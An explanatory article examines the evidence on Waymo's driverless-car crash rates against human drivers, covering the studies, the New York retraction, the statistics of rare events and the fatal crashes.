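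The checklist has 15 recommendations, divided into 43 items. Of these items, 28 are required and the rest are recommended. Some concern the quality of the comparison: a study must use the same units for the human and autonomous crash rates, address differences in how crashes are reported, and test its conclusions statistically. Where the right method is uncertain, researchers should choose the one that makes the autonomous system look worse, or show how much the result depends on the choice. Waymo's decision not to adjust its airbag benchmark for underreporting fits this rule, but its headline injury figure, which includes the 32% adjustment, fits less well.

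Other items require researchers to name their data sources, say whether a safety driver was aboard and describe the method well enough for someone else to repeat it. Researchers also should not infer from a drop in minor crashes that a fleet reduces deaths, since minor and fatal crashes may have different causes.

The checklist also advises reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. A fleet that improves from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash has halved its crash rate, while the same 250,000-mile gain from 750,000 to a million cuts the rate by only 25%. The old disengagement tables and Tesla's safety reports both use the form that the checklist advises against.

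One weakness of the checklist is that it recommends, but does not require, accounting for differences in exposure, such as where and when each side drives. A study could meet every required item and still compare a fleet in San Francisco with the national average, as long as it admitted the limitation. The checklist was not meant as a formal standard, and many items call for judgment, such as whether a method "favored conservatism". Waymo says that its safety hub complies and that work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard. Waymo's researchers assessed their own compliance in an appendix to the 2025 paper on crash types, which shows the items they think they have met.

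## What the comparisons with human drivers found

The main comparisons all found that, overall, Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The reduction ranges from about a third to 95%, depending on the city and the kind of crash. A July 2026 report from New York found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's professional drivers but more crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its authors retracted the safety analysis within weeks.

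Waymo's employees did much of this research. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, studied its first 7.14 million driverless miles, through October 2023. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to techyes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023), a copy of a news story from the time. Kusano's group later extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Swiss Re's study with Waymo used insurance claims. IIHS, which car insurers fund, published the only large comparison by researchers outside Waymo.

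| Study | Authors work for | Driverless miles | Compared with | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2023 | Waymo | 7.1 million | Published human crash rates | 85% fewer injury crashes |
| Crash-type paper, 2025 | Waymo | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with injured pedestrians |
| Insurance study, 2024 | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims against human drivers | 92% fewer bodily injury claims, 88% fewer property damage claims |
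| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | IIHS | 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo's safety hub, 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes |

The insurance study counts liability claims, which people file against a driver they hold responsible, whereas the crash studies count every collision, including those in which someone runs into a stationary Waymo. An earlier Swiss Re study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. The larger study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, a stricter benchmark. Waymo's reductions were only two percentage points smaller in that comparison, at 90% for bodily injury and 86% for property damage, so better safety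 equipment in newer cars explains very little of its advantage.

### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo published its most recent update on September 24, 2026, with data through June. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, 357 fewer airbag crashes and 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The largest reduction is in serious-injury crashes, and it is based on the fewest events. Waymo's percentages imply three such crashes (two in the Bay Area and one in Phoenix), compared with about 58 predicted by its benchmark. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 85% and 99%. The count could also rise a little, because Waymo includes a crash only after a police report confirms a serious or fatal injury, and marks the case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.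 Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Waymo's headline percentages have barely changed this year. Its March release, covering 170 million miles, gave reductions of 92% for serious injuries, 83% for airbag deployments and 82% for any injury. Its June release, covering 220 million miles, gave 94%, 82% and 82%.

Older data show a bigger change. A worked example on Waymo's site uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% below the benchmark. The current total is 79, which leaves 45 crashes in the next 200 million miles, so the rate fell from 0.48 to about 0.22 per million miles. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The software may have improved, but Waymo also expanded into new areas and may have changed which crashes it counts.

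A decline in safety would take just as long to show up in cumulative figures. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If its rate of airbag crashes had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Anyone watching for a bad software release would need the quarterly figures.

### Which crashes Waymo avoids

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 82% overall, but it ranges from half for some crash types to nearly 100% for others. The table gives Waymo's figures through June 2026.

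| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
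| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

If one driver is mainly to blame for a typical two-car crash, an average driver causes about half of the two-car crashes they are in. A car that never caused a crash, but was no better than a person at avoiding other people's mistakes, would therefore have about half as many of these crashes as an average driver. Waymo's front-to-rear result is close to that, and the data from Teoh and colleagues fit the same explanation. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. A car waiting at a light can do little about the driver behind it, and other cars ran into the back of Waymos only 40% less often, a difference small enough to be chance.

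Waymo's reduction in crashes at intersections is far more than half, so its cars are probably avoiding many crashes that other drivers would have caused. Waymo attributes most of the effect to detecting vehicles that run red lights and responding in time. That seems plausible, but crash counts alone cannot confirm it, because a general habit of entering intersections cautiously would produce much the same numbers. Intersection crashes make up 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided, or nearly half of its estimated benefit.

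The difference in airbag crashes also varies by crash type. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 241, and none in single-vehicle crashes, where it predicts 54. The differences were not statistically significant for head-on crashes (nine against an expected 13) or secondary crashes (19 against an expected 30).

An airbag went off in the Waymo itself in about 13 of Waymo's 79 airbag crashes. Waymo's rate of these crashes is 95% below the human benchmark for airbags going off in a driver's own car. Someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo may care more about this figure than about the 82% reduction for all vehicles, which is the better guide to the effect on everyone else.

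### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues took human crashes from police records in Arizona, California and Texas and human mileage from federal statistics, rather than using Waymo's benchmark. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, over 222 billion miles. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

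The result depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the crash narratives. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and the researchers judged 308 of them too minor for a reasonable person to report. Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate if they had counted all 372, and 88% lower if they had counted only the 25 they were confident a person would have reported.

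Police were involved in some way in 16% of the crashes that the researchers excluded across all companies. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, adding those crashes back would raise Waymo's total to about 113, and its crash rate would still be 44% below the human rate. Waymo therefore still seems to crash less often overall, though the 68% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

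The 81% reduction in injury crashes is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In another seven, the company did not know how badly anyone was hurt. Counting all seven as injury crashes, without changing the figure for human drivers, would lower the reduction to 72%.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when it had occupants. If those 31 cars had been occupied, and their crashes had injured people as often as the others did, the reduction would have been about 74%. Empty cars may matter more in future, since Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo drove nearly half of its recent miles in California without a passenger.

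Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its 82% reduction in airbag crashes is therefore good evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the benefit. A city might also count an empty car as a safety gain, because no one inside can be hurt, unless robotaxis add so much traffic that total crashes rise.

The IIHS sample is too small to confirm most of Waymo's results for people outside cars. It includes one crash with a pedestrian, which is fewer than expected but could be due to chance. It also includes three crashes with cyclists, about 19% more than expected at the human rate. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 62% fewer to more than three times as many. Waymo's own data are much more informative, with nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65.

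Waymo's car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes. The researchers thought it was the primary contributor in five crashes and possibly in another five. The 68% comparison does not depend on these judgments, because it counts crashes regardless of fault for both Waymo and human drivers.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

IIHS and Waymo agree almost exactly on injuries overall, but for San Francisco the IIHS headline figure is 35% and Waymo's is 90%. The percentages in the table are reductions compared with human drivers, and the IIHS injury figures are calculated from its published counts.

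| Area | All reportable crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Airbag crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 35% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 78% | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 4% more | No Waymo injury crashes | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | Not covered | Not covered | 87% | 92% |
| All areas | 68% | 81% | 82% | 82% |

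Much of the difference disappears when both columns measure injuries. The 35% covers every crash that someone might have reported to the police, including those with only property damage. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction in San Francisco, similar to the reductions in the other cities.

The 35% reduction is also probably too low, because California's records are missing many property-damage crashes by human drivers. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in the IIHS data for San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix. If the true share in San Francisco were the same as in Phoenix, the human rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's reduction would be 65%. This likely overcorrects, since a crowded city with many pedestrians may well have more injuries per crash, and Arizona's damage threshold for reporting a crash is lower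 than California's.

Federal estimates show that human driving in the San Francisco area rose by 29% in 2024, when Waymo drove most of its miles there. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting. With the 2023 human rate, Waymo's overall reduction in San Francisco would be 43% instead of 35%. The 35% estimate is also imprecise because Waymo had only 25 crashes in the city. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 58%.

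The remaining gap, between 76% and 90% for injuries, comes mainly from the human benchmarks. IIHS puts the human injury rate at 1.28 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71, about five times as high. The two rates cover different areas. Waymo's cars drove mostly within San Francisco during the study, but IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding cities. In the 2022 police data, San Francisco County had 3.98 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, about three times the IIHS rate. Waymo then adjusts for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

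Waymo's benchmark more closely matches where its cars were driving, but it depends on more assumptions. Dropping one of them, the adjustment for unreported injuries, would lower the estimated injury reduction for San Francisco only from 90% to 85%. The IIHS injury estimate for the city is based on five Waymo crashes, so its confidence interval is wide, roughly 43% to 92%, and includes both figures.

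The results for injuries overall, 81% and 82%, are within a point of each other partly by luck. Waymo's benchmark for all areas is 2.5 times the human rate that IIHS used, and Waymo counted 2.4 times as many of its own injury crashes per mile as IIHS did. People rarely report crashes in which, for example, someone complains of pain but walks away. IIHS left these crashes out, while Waymo counted them and raised the human rate to compensate. Both methods try to correct the same mismatch in reporting, so their similar results make each more believable.

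Differences in how human and Waymo mileage is split among cities introduce little error. The overall IIHS human rate is weighted by where people drive, so Los Angeles makes up 41% of it but only 10% of Waymo's miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city would change the reduction from 68% to 67% for all crashes and from 81% to 80% for injuries.

The Austin figure provides almost no evidence of how Waymo drives there because it is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The plausible range runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in its Austin service, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

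Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is smallest in Los Angeles, at 65%, but coverage there has focused on the number of crashes. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in the city had tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile had fallen and most crashes were minor. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) also described an improving record, with caveats. The falling rate of reported crashes may partly reflect looser federal reporting rules since June 2025, so the rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments are a more reliable guide to whether the cars have improved.

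### The New York claim and its retraction

New York still requires a human behind the wheel, and robotaxis there would replace professional drivers. In July 2026 the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans therefore compared Waymo's national record with that of the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, and found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile. Open Plans' press release, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, gave more emphasis to crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's rate for these was one and a half times that of the city's for-hire vehicles, and its Bay Area rate was more than three times as high.

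City Journal, a policy magazine that supports legalizing robotaxis in the city, gave the numbers in its rebuttal. Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles (0.014 per million), while the for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles in 2025 (0.009 per million). If the two fleets were equally safe, Waymo would still have three or more of the 19 crashes over a third of the time. The researchers called Waymo's rate "significantly higher" in their report, although they had published overlapping confidence intervals and acknowledged that the rates might be comparable.

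One crash accounted for the whole difference between the two fleets' rates. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. A person driving a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit the line of waiting cars, killed someone in one of them and pushed that car into the Waymo. Without this crash, Waymo's rate would have been 0.009, the same as the for-hire fleet's. Removing only this crash would be unfair, because the for-hire drivers may also have been unable to avoid some of their 16 crashes. But a comparison that changes this much with one crash cannot show which fleet is safer.

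An even bigger problem was that the researchers defined serious injury differently for the two groups. For the for-hire vehicles, they used a city category called "critical injury", which means an immediate threat to life or likely long-term disability. Their figure for all New York drivers used a much broader category that included concussions and fractures. City Journal, which credited Jonathan Nolan with spotting the mismatch, pointed out that all drivers had about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, while for-hire drivers had 16 serious crashes and 15 fatal ones. Those figures would mean that for-hire drivers almost never seriously injured someone without killing them.

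If for-hire drivers had the same ratio as everyone else, they would have had about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate would be about one eighth of theirs. The mismatch probably also explains the claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than the average New Yorker. The same report found that for-hire drivers had a slightly higher rate of injury crashes overall than other drivers.

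Waymo raised objections too, and the researchers withdrew the safety analysis. They cited discrepancies in the city's data and in its definitions of serious crashes, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Their revised report found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the for-hire fleet, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). An 87% reduction leaves about one eighth as many of these serious crashes, which is almost the same as City Journal's estimate.

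The revised comparison still does not show how Waymo would perform in New York, because it compares driving in Phoenix, Los Angeles and other cities with driving on New York's slower, more crowded streets. Waymo had warned against extrapolating its record from one place to another, and that warning also applies when the result favors Waymo. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but asks for more miles in more conditions. It also recommends that robotaxi companies compare themselves with professional drivers before they get a license. This is sensible, provided the city first records serious injuries the same way for both groups.

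### How independent the evidence is

Several people outside Waymo have endorsed its results, but most have worked from the data the company publishes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who found 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over nearly 100 million miles. Such an analysis can reveal a mistake in Waymo's calculations, but it would repeat any error in the data.

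The IIHS study is more independent because its researchers calculated their own human crash rates and judged severity themselves, but they still relied on Waymo for its mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. The overall 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than threefold, but a 54% overstatement in San Francisco would erase the 35% reduction there. There is no sign that Waymo has inflated its mileage.

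Insurance claims offer a different kind of check because the people who file them are outside Waymo and have money at stake, so they are unlikely to stay quiet to protect the company's record. However, four of the six people who wrote the 25.3-million-mile study are also listed as Waymo employees on the company's 7.1-million-mile paper, and the study had to use Waymo's mileage data. A repeat of the study by an insurer, with more recent claims and no Waymo co-authors, would be valuable.

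Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June release that the consistency of the results across cities strengthens the conclusions. That consistency makes it less likely that errors in one state's police records explain them, but a mistake in how Waymo counts its miles would skew every city's figures in the same direction.

None of these studies gives a crash rate for any robotaxi company other than Waymo. Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argued in January that nobody yet knows whether autonomous vehicles in general are safer than people. That is still true of Zoox and Tesla's robotaxis, but it is too pessimistic about Waymo's injury crashes on surface streets, where police records, airbag counts and insurance claims all show a large advantage over human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low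 human driver safety bar* (2026) accepted the IIHS result but objected that human drivers are too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues similarly write that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

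## How many miles a safety claim needs

The largest of Waymo's headline improvements, the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, is based on a count of three such crashes. With the same cars and software, chance alone could have made it one or five. A small count limits what anyone can conclude, however many miles the cars have driven, so 271.3 million miles are plenty for a claim about airbag crashes but not yet enough for one about deaths.

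### From a count to a limit on the rate

Suppose every mile a fleet drives carries the same tiny chance of a crash, λ, and one crash does not make another more likely. Over n miles the fleet will have μ = λn crashes on average. The chance of exactly k crashes is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

In a Poisson distribution with an average of three crashes, the chance of exactly three is 22%, the chance of none is 5%, and the chance of six or more is 8%.

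A fleet with no crashes is the easiest case, because the formula shrinks to e^(−λn). A skeptic can ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the limit is

λ = 3 / n

By the rule of three, a company whose cars have driven 3 million miles without a crash can say with 95% confidence that they crash no more than once per million miles. Even if Tesla's "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles meant no airbag crashes, the true rate could be as high as 7.9 airbag crashes per million miles, more than three times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin.

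The same rule gives the distance a fleet must drive without a crash of a given type to show that it is no worse than people. For airbag crashes, that distance is 1.9 million miles, at Waymo's overall benchmark of 1.61 per million miles. For serious-injury crashes, it is about 14 million miles. For fatal crashes, it is about 153 million miles, at the 2021 national rate of 1.96 vehicles per 100 million miles.

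For a fleet that has had crashes, the calculation gives a range of crash rates. At the highest rate in the range, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing this few crashes or fewer. At the lowest, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing this many or more. Waymo uses this method for its error bars. Because the method allows 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one, the upper limit for a count of zero is 3.7 events, not 3. The range narrows slowly as crashes accumulate. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 100 crashes, and to within 10% about 400.

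### The RAND study

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, applied this kind of arithmetic to autonomous vehicles. Google's fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. The study's benchmarks for human drivers were the 2013 national rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

The study asked how far cars would have to drive without a single failure to show that they were no worse than people, which is the rule of three again. It then allowed for failures and asked how far they would have to drive to measure their own failure rate to within 20%. For deaths that takes 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Finally, it asked how many miles it would take to show that cars 20% safer than people really were safer. The formula for this is

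n = λ_A · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_H − λ_A)]²

where λ_A is the cars' true rate and λ_H is the human rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, to show a rate no worse than people's | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
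| To measure the cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show that cars 20% safer than people are safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock converted the miles into years by imagining 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that companies could not establish the technology's safety by test-driving before selling it, and recommended simulation, other kinds of testing, pilot programs and rules that change as evidence comes in.

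RAND's imaginary fleet would drive 21.9 million miles a year. Waymo said in its June 2026 release that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it covers the same distance in less than six weeks. But Waymo drives those miles on public streets, mostly as part of a commercial service. RAND was right in its main point, that evidence about deaths would arrive only after companies had put large numbers of cars on the road.

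The billions of miles in the table also depend on assuming a 20% improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles. If they were 80% safer, the formula would give 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a test with no deaths would need more. The formula uses an approximation that works for more than about 30 events, and fewer than one death would be expected over that distance. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles. A large improvement therefore takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one, though for deaths it still takes hundreds of millions.

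### What 271.3 million miles show

The table applies the exact method to Waymo's record through June 2026. All rates are per 100 million miles. The human rate for fatal crashes is the national rate for 2021, and the other human rates are Waymo's local benchmarks.

| Type of crash | Waymo's count | Waymo's rate | 95% interval | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployment | 79 | 29 | 23 to 36 | 161 |
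| Serious injury or death | 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.2 | 21 |
| Death | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 2.7 | 2.0 |

For serious-injury crashes, the interval corresponds to 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the whole distance, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Even the upper end is 85% below the benchmark. Three observed crashes are enough for a strong conclusion because the expected number was so large.

When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the group with fewer miles. Waymo demonstrates this on its safety hub, where it recalculated the interval for an earlier count of airbag crashes using different amounts of human driving as the benchmark. Once the benchmark included more than 100 million miles, adding more made almost no difference. This answers the objection some people raise that Waymo's total is tiny beside the more than 3 trillion miles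 Americans drive each year.

Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. In June, Waymo reported that its cars had been in no serious-injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have been in about 1.2. If Waymo's cars crashed at the same rate as that driver, they would still have had a 30% chance of no such crashes over that distance. The hub now shows a 100% reduction for Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have had about 1.9 crashes, but the data are still compatible with a crash rate almost twice that of human drivers.

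### The fatal crashes

Waymo's reports to NHTSA include two fatal crashes in its five areas through June 2026. The California State Assembly also counted two deaths in the federal reports from all autonomous vehicle companies since 2021.

The first was the January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. A test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but it had a safety driver. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724*, the Waymo spun after the first impact, the speeding vehicle struck its side, and it then hit a car that had just begun to move.

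The second happened in Tempe at 1:21 a.m. one night in September 2025. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713*, Waymo describes an empty car slowing to turn right into a parking lot, with its signal on, and yielding to a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The Waymo was moving at 8 miles per hour when a motorcyclist ran into its rear left corner. The motorcyclist fell into the road, where a passing car struck the rider and drove away.

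A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the period and the five areas that the latest hub data cover. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that, according to police, a driver hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) adds Waymo's account that the empty car had detected the man about 150 feet ahead and slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour before he struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault.

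At the national rate, human drivers would have been in about 5.3 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo was in two, which is 62% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 95% fewer to 36% more. A fleet no safer than average would have two or fewer about one time in ten. Waymo is therefore unlikely to be much worse than people at avoiding fatal crashes, but its record doesn't establish that it is better. Waymo says the same about its local comparison, and it doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for that result to be statistically significant.

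None of the three deaths seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but leaving them out would be fair only if the human rate also left out crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. Suppose Waymo has caused no fatal crashes. By the rule of three, it could still be causing up to 1.1 per 100 million miles. Crashes killed 1.37 people per 100 million miles in 2021, but human drivers caused fewer fatal crashes than that, because some crashes kill more than one person and pedestrians and others cause some of them. Even a perfect record would therefore be only borderline evidence that Waymo causes fewer fatal crashes than people do.

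Judging fault is harder than counting crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes a crash in Phoenix in which a Waymo braked for a cat and several cars then ran into the Waymo and one another. Waymo's report does not give enough detail to tell whether the Waymo should have seen the cat sooner and stopped more gently.

### Does it take a billion miles?

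"No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. He thinks Waymo will have to drive a billion miles before anyone does. The magazine also reports that Waymo has walked back a claim that its technology was "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities".

A billion miles is a reasonable but arbitrary benchmark. Human drivers would be in about 20 fatal crashes over that distance at the national rate, and Waymo would need to be in ten or fewer to show a statistically significant difference. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, it would have about a 60% chance of showing that difference. If its true rate were only 20% lower, the chance would be under one in ten.

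A large difference in safety should show up in fewer miles, and Waymo's mileage would already have been enough to show one if it had been in no fatal crashes. After two, it needs about 370 million miles in total, without another fatal crash. If the Dallas crash and the miles from cities outside the five areas are included, it needs about 450 million. Each further death adds roughly 75 million miles to the target. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo could reach 450 million around the middle of 2027, but at its current rate of fatal crashes it should expect one or two more before then, even if none of them is its fault.

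Another objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that the question should be how much a driving record adds to the confidence a company could already justify, since nobody builds an autonomous vehicle without extensive precautions. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that Waymo's rate of fatal crashes equals the human rate or that it is one fifth of it. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are 2.8 times as likely under the lower rate. This record should raise a person's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to about 74%, or from 90% to 96%, in which case most of the confidence came from other sources.

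Waymo offers some evidence of this other kind. Its cars are designed not to speed and cannot be drunk or distracted, which removes several leading causes of death on the road. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. But the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

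### Serious injuries as a proxy for deaths

If deaths are too rare to count, a more common outcome could stand in for them. Within days of the RAND study, Bishop (2016), a safety engineer, suggested on the same mailing list counting crashes instead, because seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes in driverless cars from being fatal. Serious injuries are a better proxy than crashes in general because they are much closer to deaths in severity.

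An imperfect proxy is enough here. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so its fatal-crash rate cannot exceed its rate for the whole category, which is at most about 3.2 per 100 million miles. The fatal-crash rate is below the national human rate of 1.96 if we assume that fewer than about 60% of Waymo's serious crashes are fatal. The share for human drivers is far lower, at about 7% in the New York data and about 9% when the national fatal-crash rate is divided by Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes.

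For Waymo, though, two of three serious crashes so far appear to have been fatal. The hub's rates imply two serious crashes in the Bay Area and one in Phoenix, and the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe would account for two of them. The third may be a November 2023 crash in San Francisco, described in The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. The fleeing car hit a Waymo and another vehicle and then two pedestrians, one of whom suffered major injuries. If 9% of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, the chance of at least two fatal crashes in three would be only about 2%.

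A plausible explanation is that the serious crashes Waymo's cars still have are more likely to kill. The cars avoid most of the crashes in which a driver misjudges a turn or misses a red light. The serious crashes that remain are mainly those in which somebody else drives into a Waymo, often very fast. If those crashes are deadlier, a company can prevent 95% of serious crashes but a smaller share of deaths.

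Three crashes are a weak basis for that theory, and most of the newer ones are evidence against it. The Machine Record lists a crash in Scottsdale in June 2026 that seriously hurt the other driver. The hub may not yet count it because Waymo waits for a police report. The Machine Record also lists crashes in Los Angeles in July and September and in Atlanta in October that caused serious injuries but no deaths. In all four crashes, another vehicle left its lane and hit the Waymo. If the police confirm all these injuries, two of seven serious crashes in the hub's five areas will have been fatal. If Waymo's serious crashes were fatal as often as human drivers' are, the chance of at least two fatal crashes in seven would be about 13%. Adding the fatal crash in Dallas, which is outside those areas, would make it three of eight and lower the chance to about 3%.

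The new crashes would also weaken the headline claim. The June, July and September cases would bring Waymo's total to six serious crashes by the end of September, compared with about 69 expected if it kept driving 4 million miles a week. That would be a 91% reduction, with an interval from 81% to 97%.

Data on serious injuries are therefore good evidence that Waymo reduces deaths, but poor evidence of by how much. Some enthusiasts apply the 95% figure to deaths when they estimate how many lives robotaxis could save. This assumes that the mix of crashes stays the same, which is the assumption Waymo's record gives most reason to doubt.

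### What the interval leaves out

A 95% interval accounts only for chance variation in the count. It treats the human benchmark as exact, and Kalra and Paddock gave several reasons why it isn't. One year's figures are only an estimate of the underlying rate, many injuries go unreported, and human driving changes over time. The national death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but had risen to 1.37 by 2021. The New Republic puts last year's deaths at 36,640, which would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles if Americans drove as much as in 2022. Lowering the fatal-crash benchmark in proportion would reduce the number of fatal crashes expected of Waymo from 5.3 to about 4.4.

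Waymo's advantage in serious injuries would lose statistical significance only if the benchmark were more than six times too high. If the true number expected were 29 instead of 58, the reduction would still be at least 70%. For deaths, the conclusion can depend on which benchmark is used. Waymo's two fatal crashes would be significantly fewer than expected if the local rate were above 2.7 per 100 million miles, but average if it were 0.7.

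The Poisson formula also assumes that crashes are independent. In November 2026, a speeding driver in Phoenix hit a Waymo and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record. Waymo's method counts vehicles, so this single event would add two to any category it falls into. Such cases will become more common as the fleet grows. If all crashes came in pairs, the correct interval would be about 40% wider than the published one. A software fault shared by every car could produce a much larger cluster, and a record without such a fault so far gives little idea of how likely one is. The formula assumes a constant crash rate too, but Waymo changed its software many times during the count.

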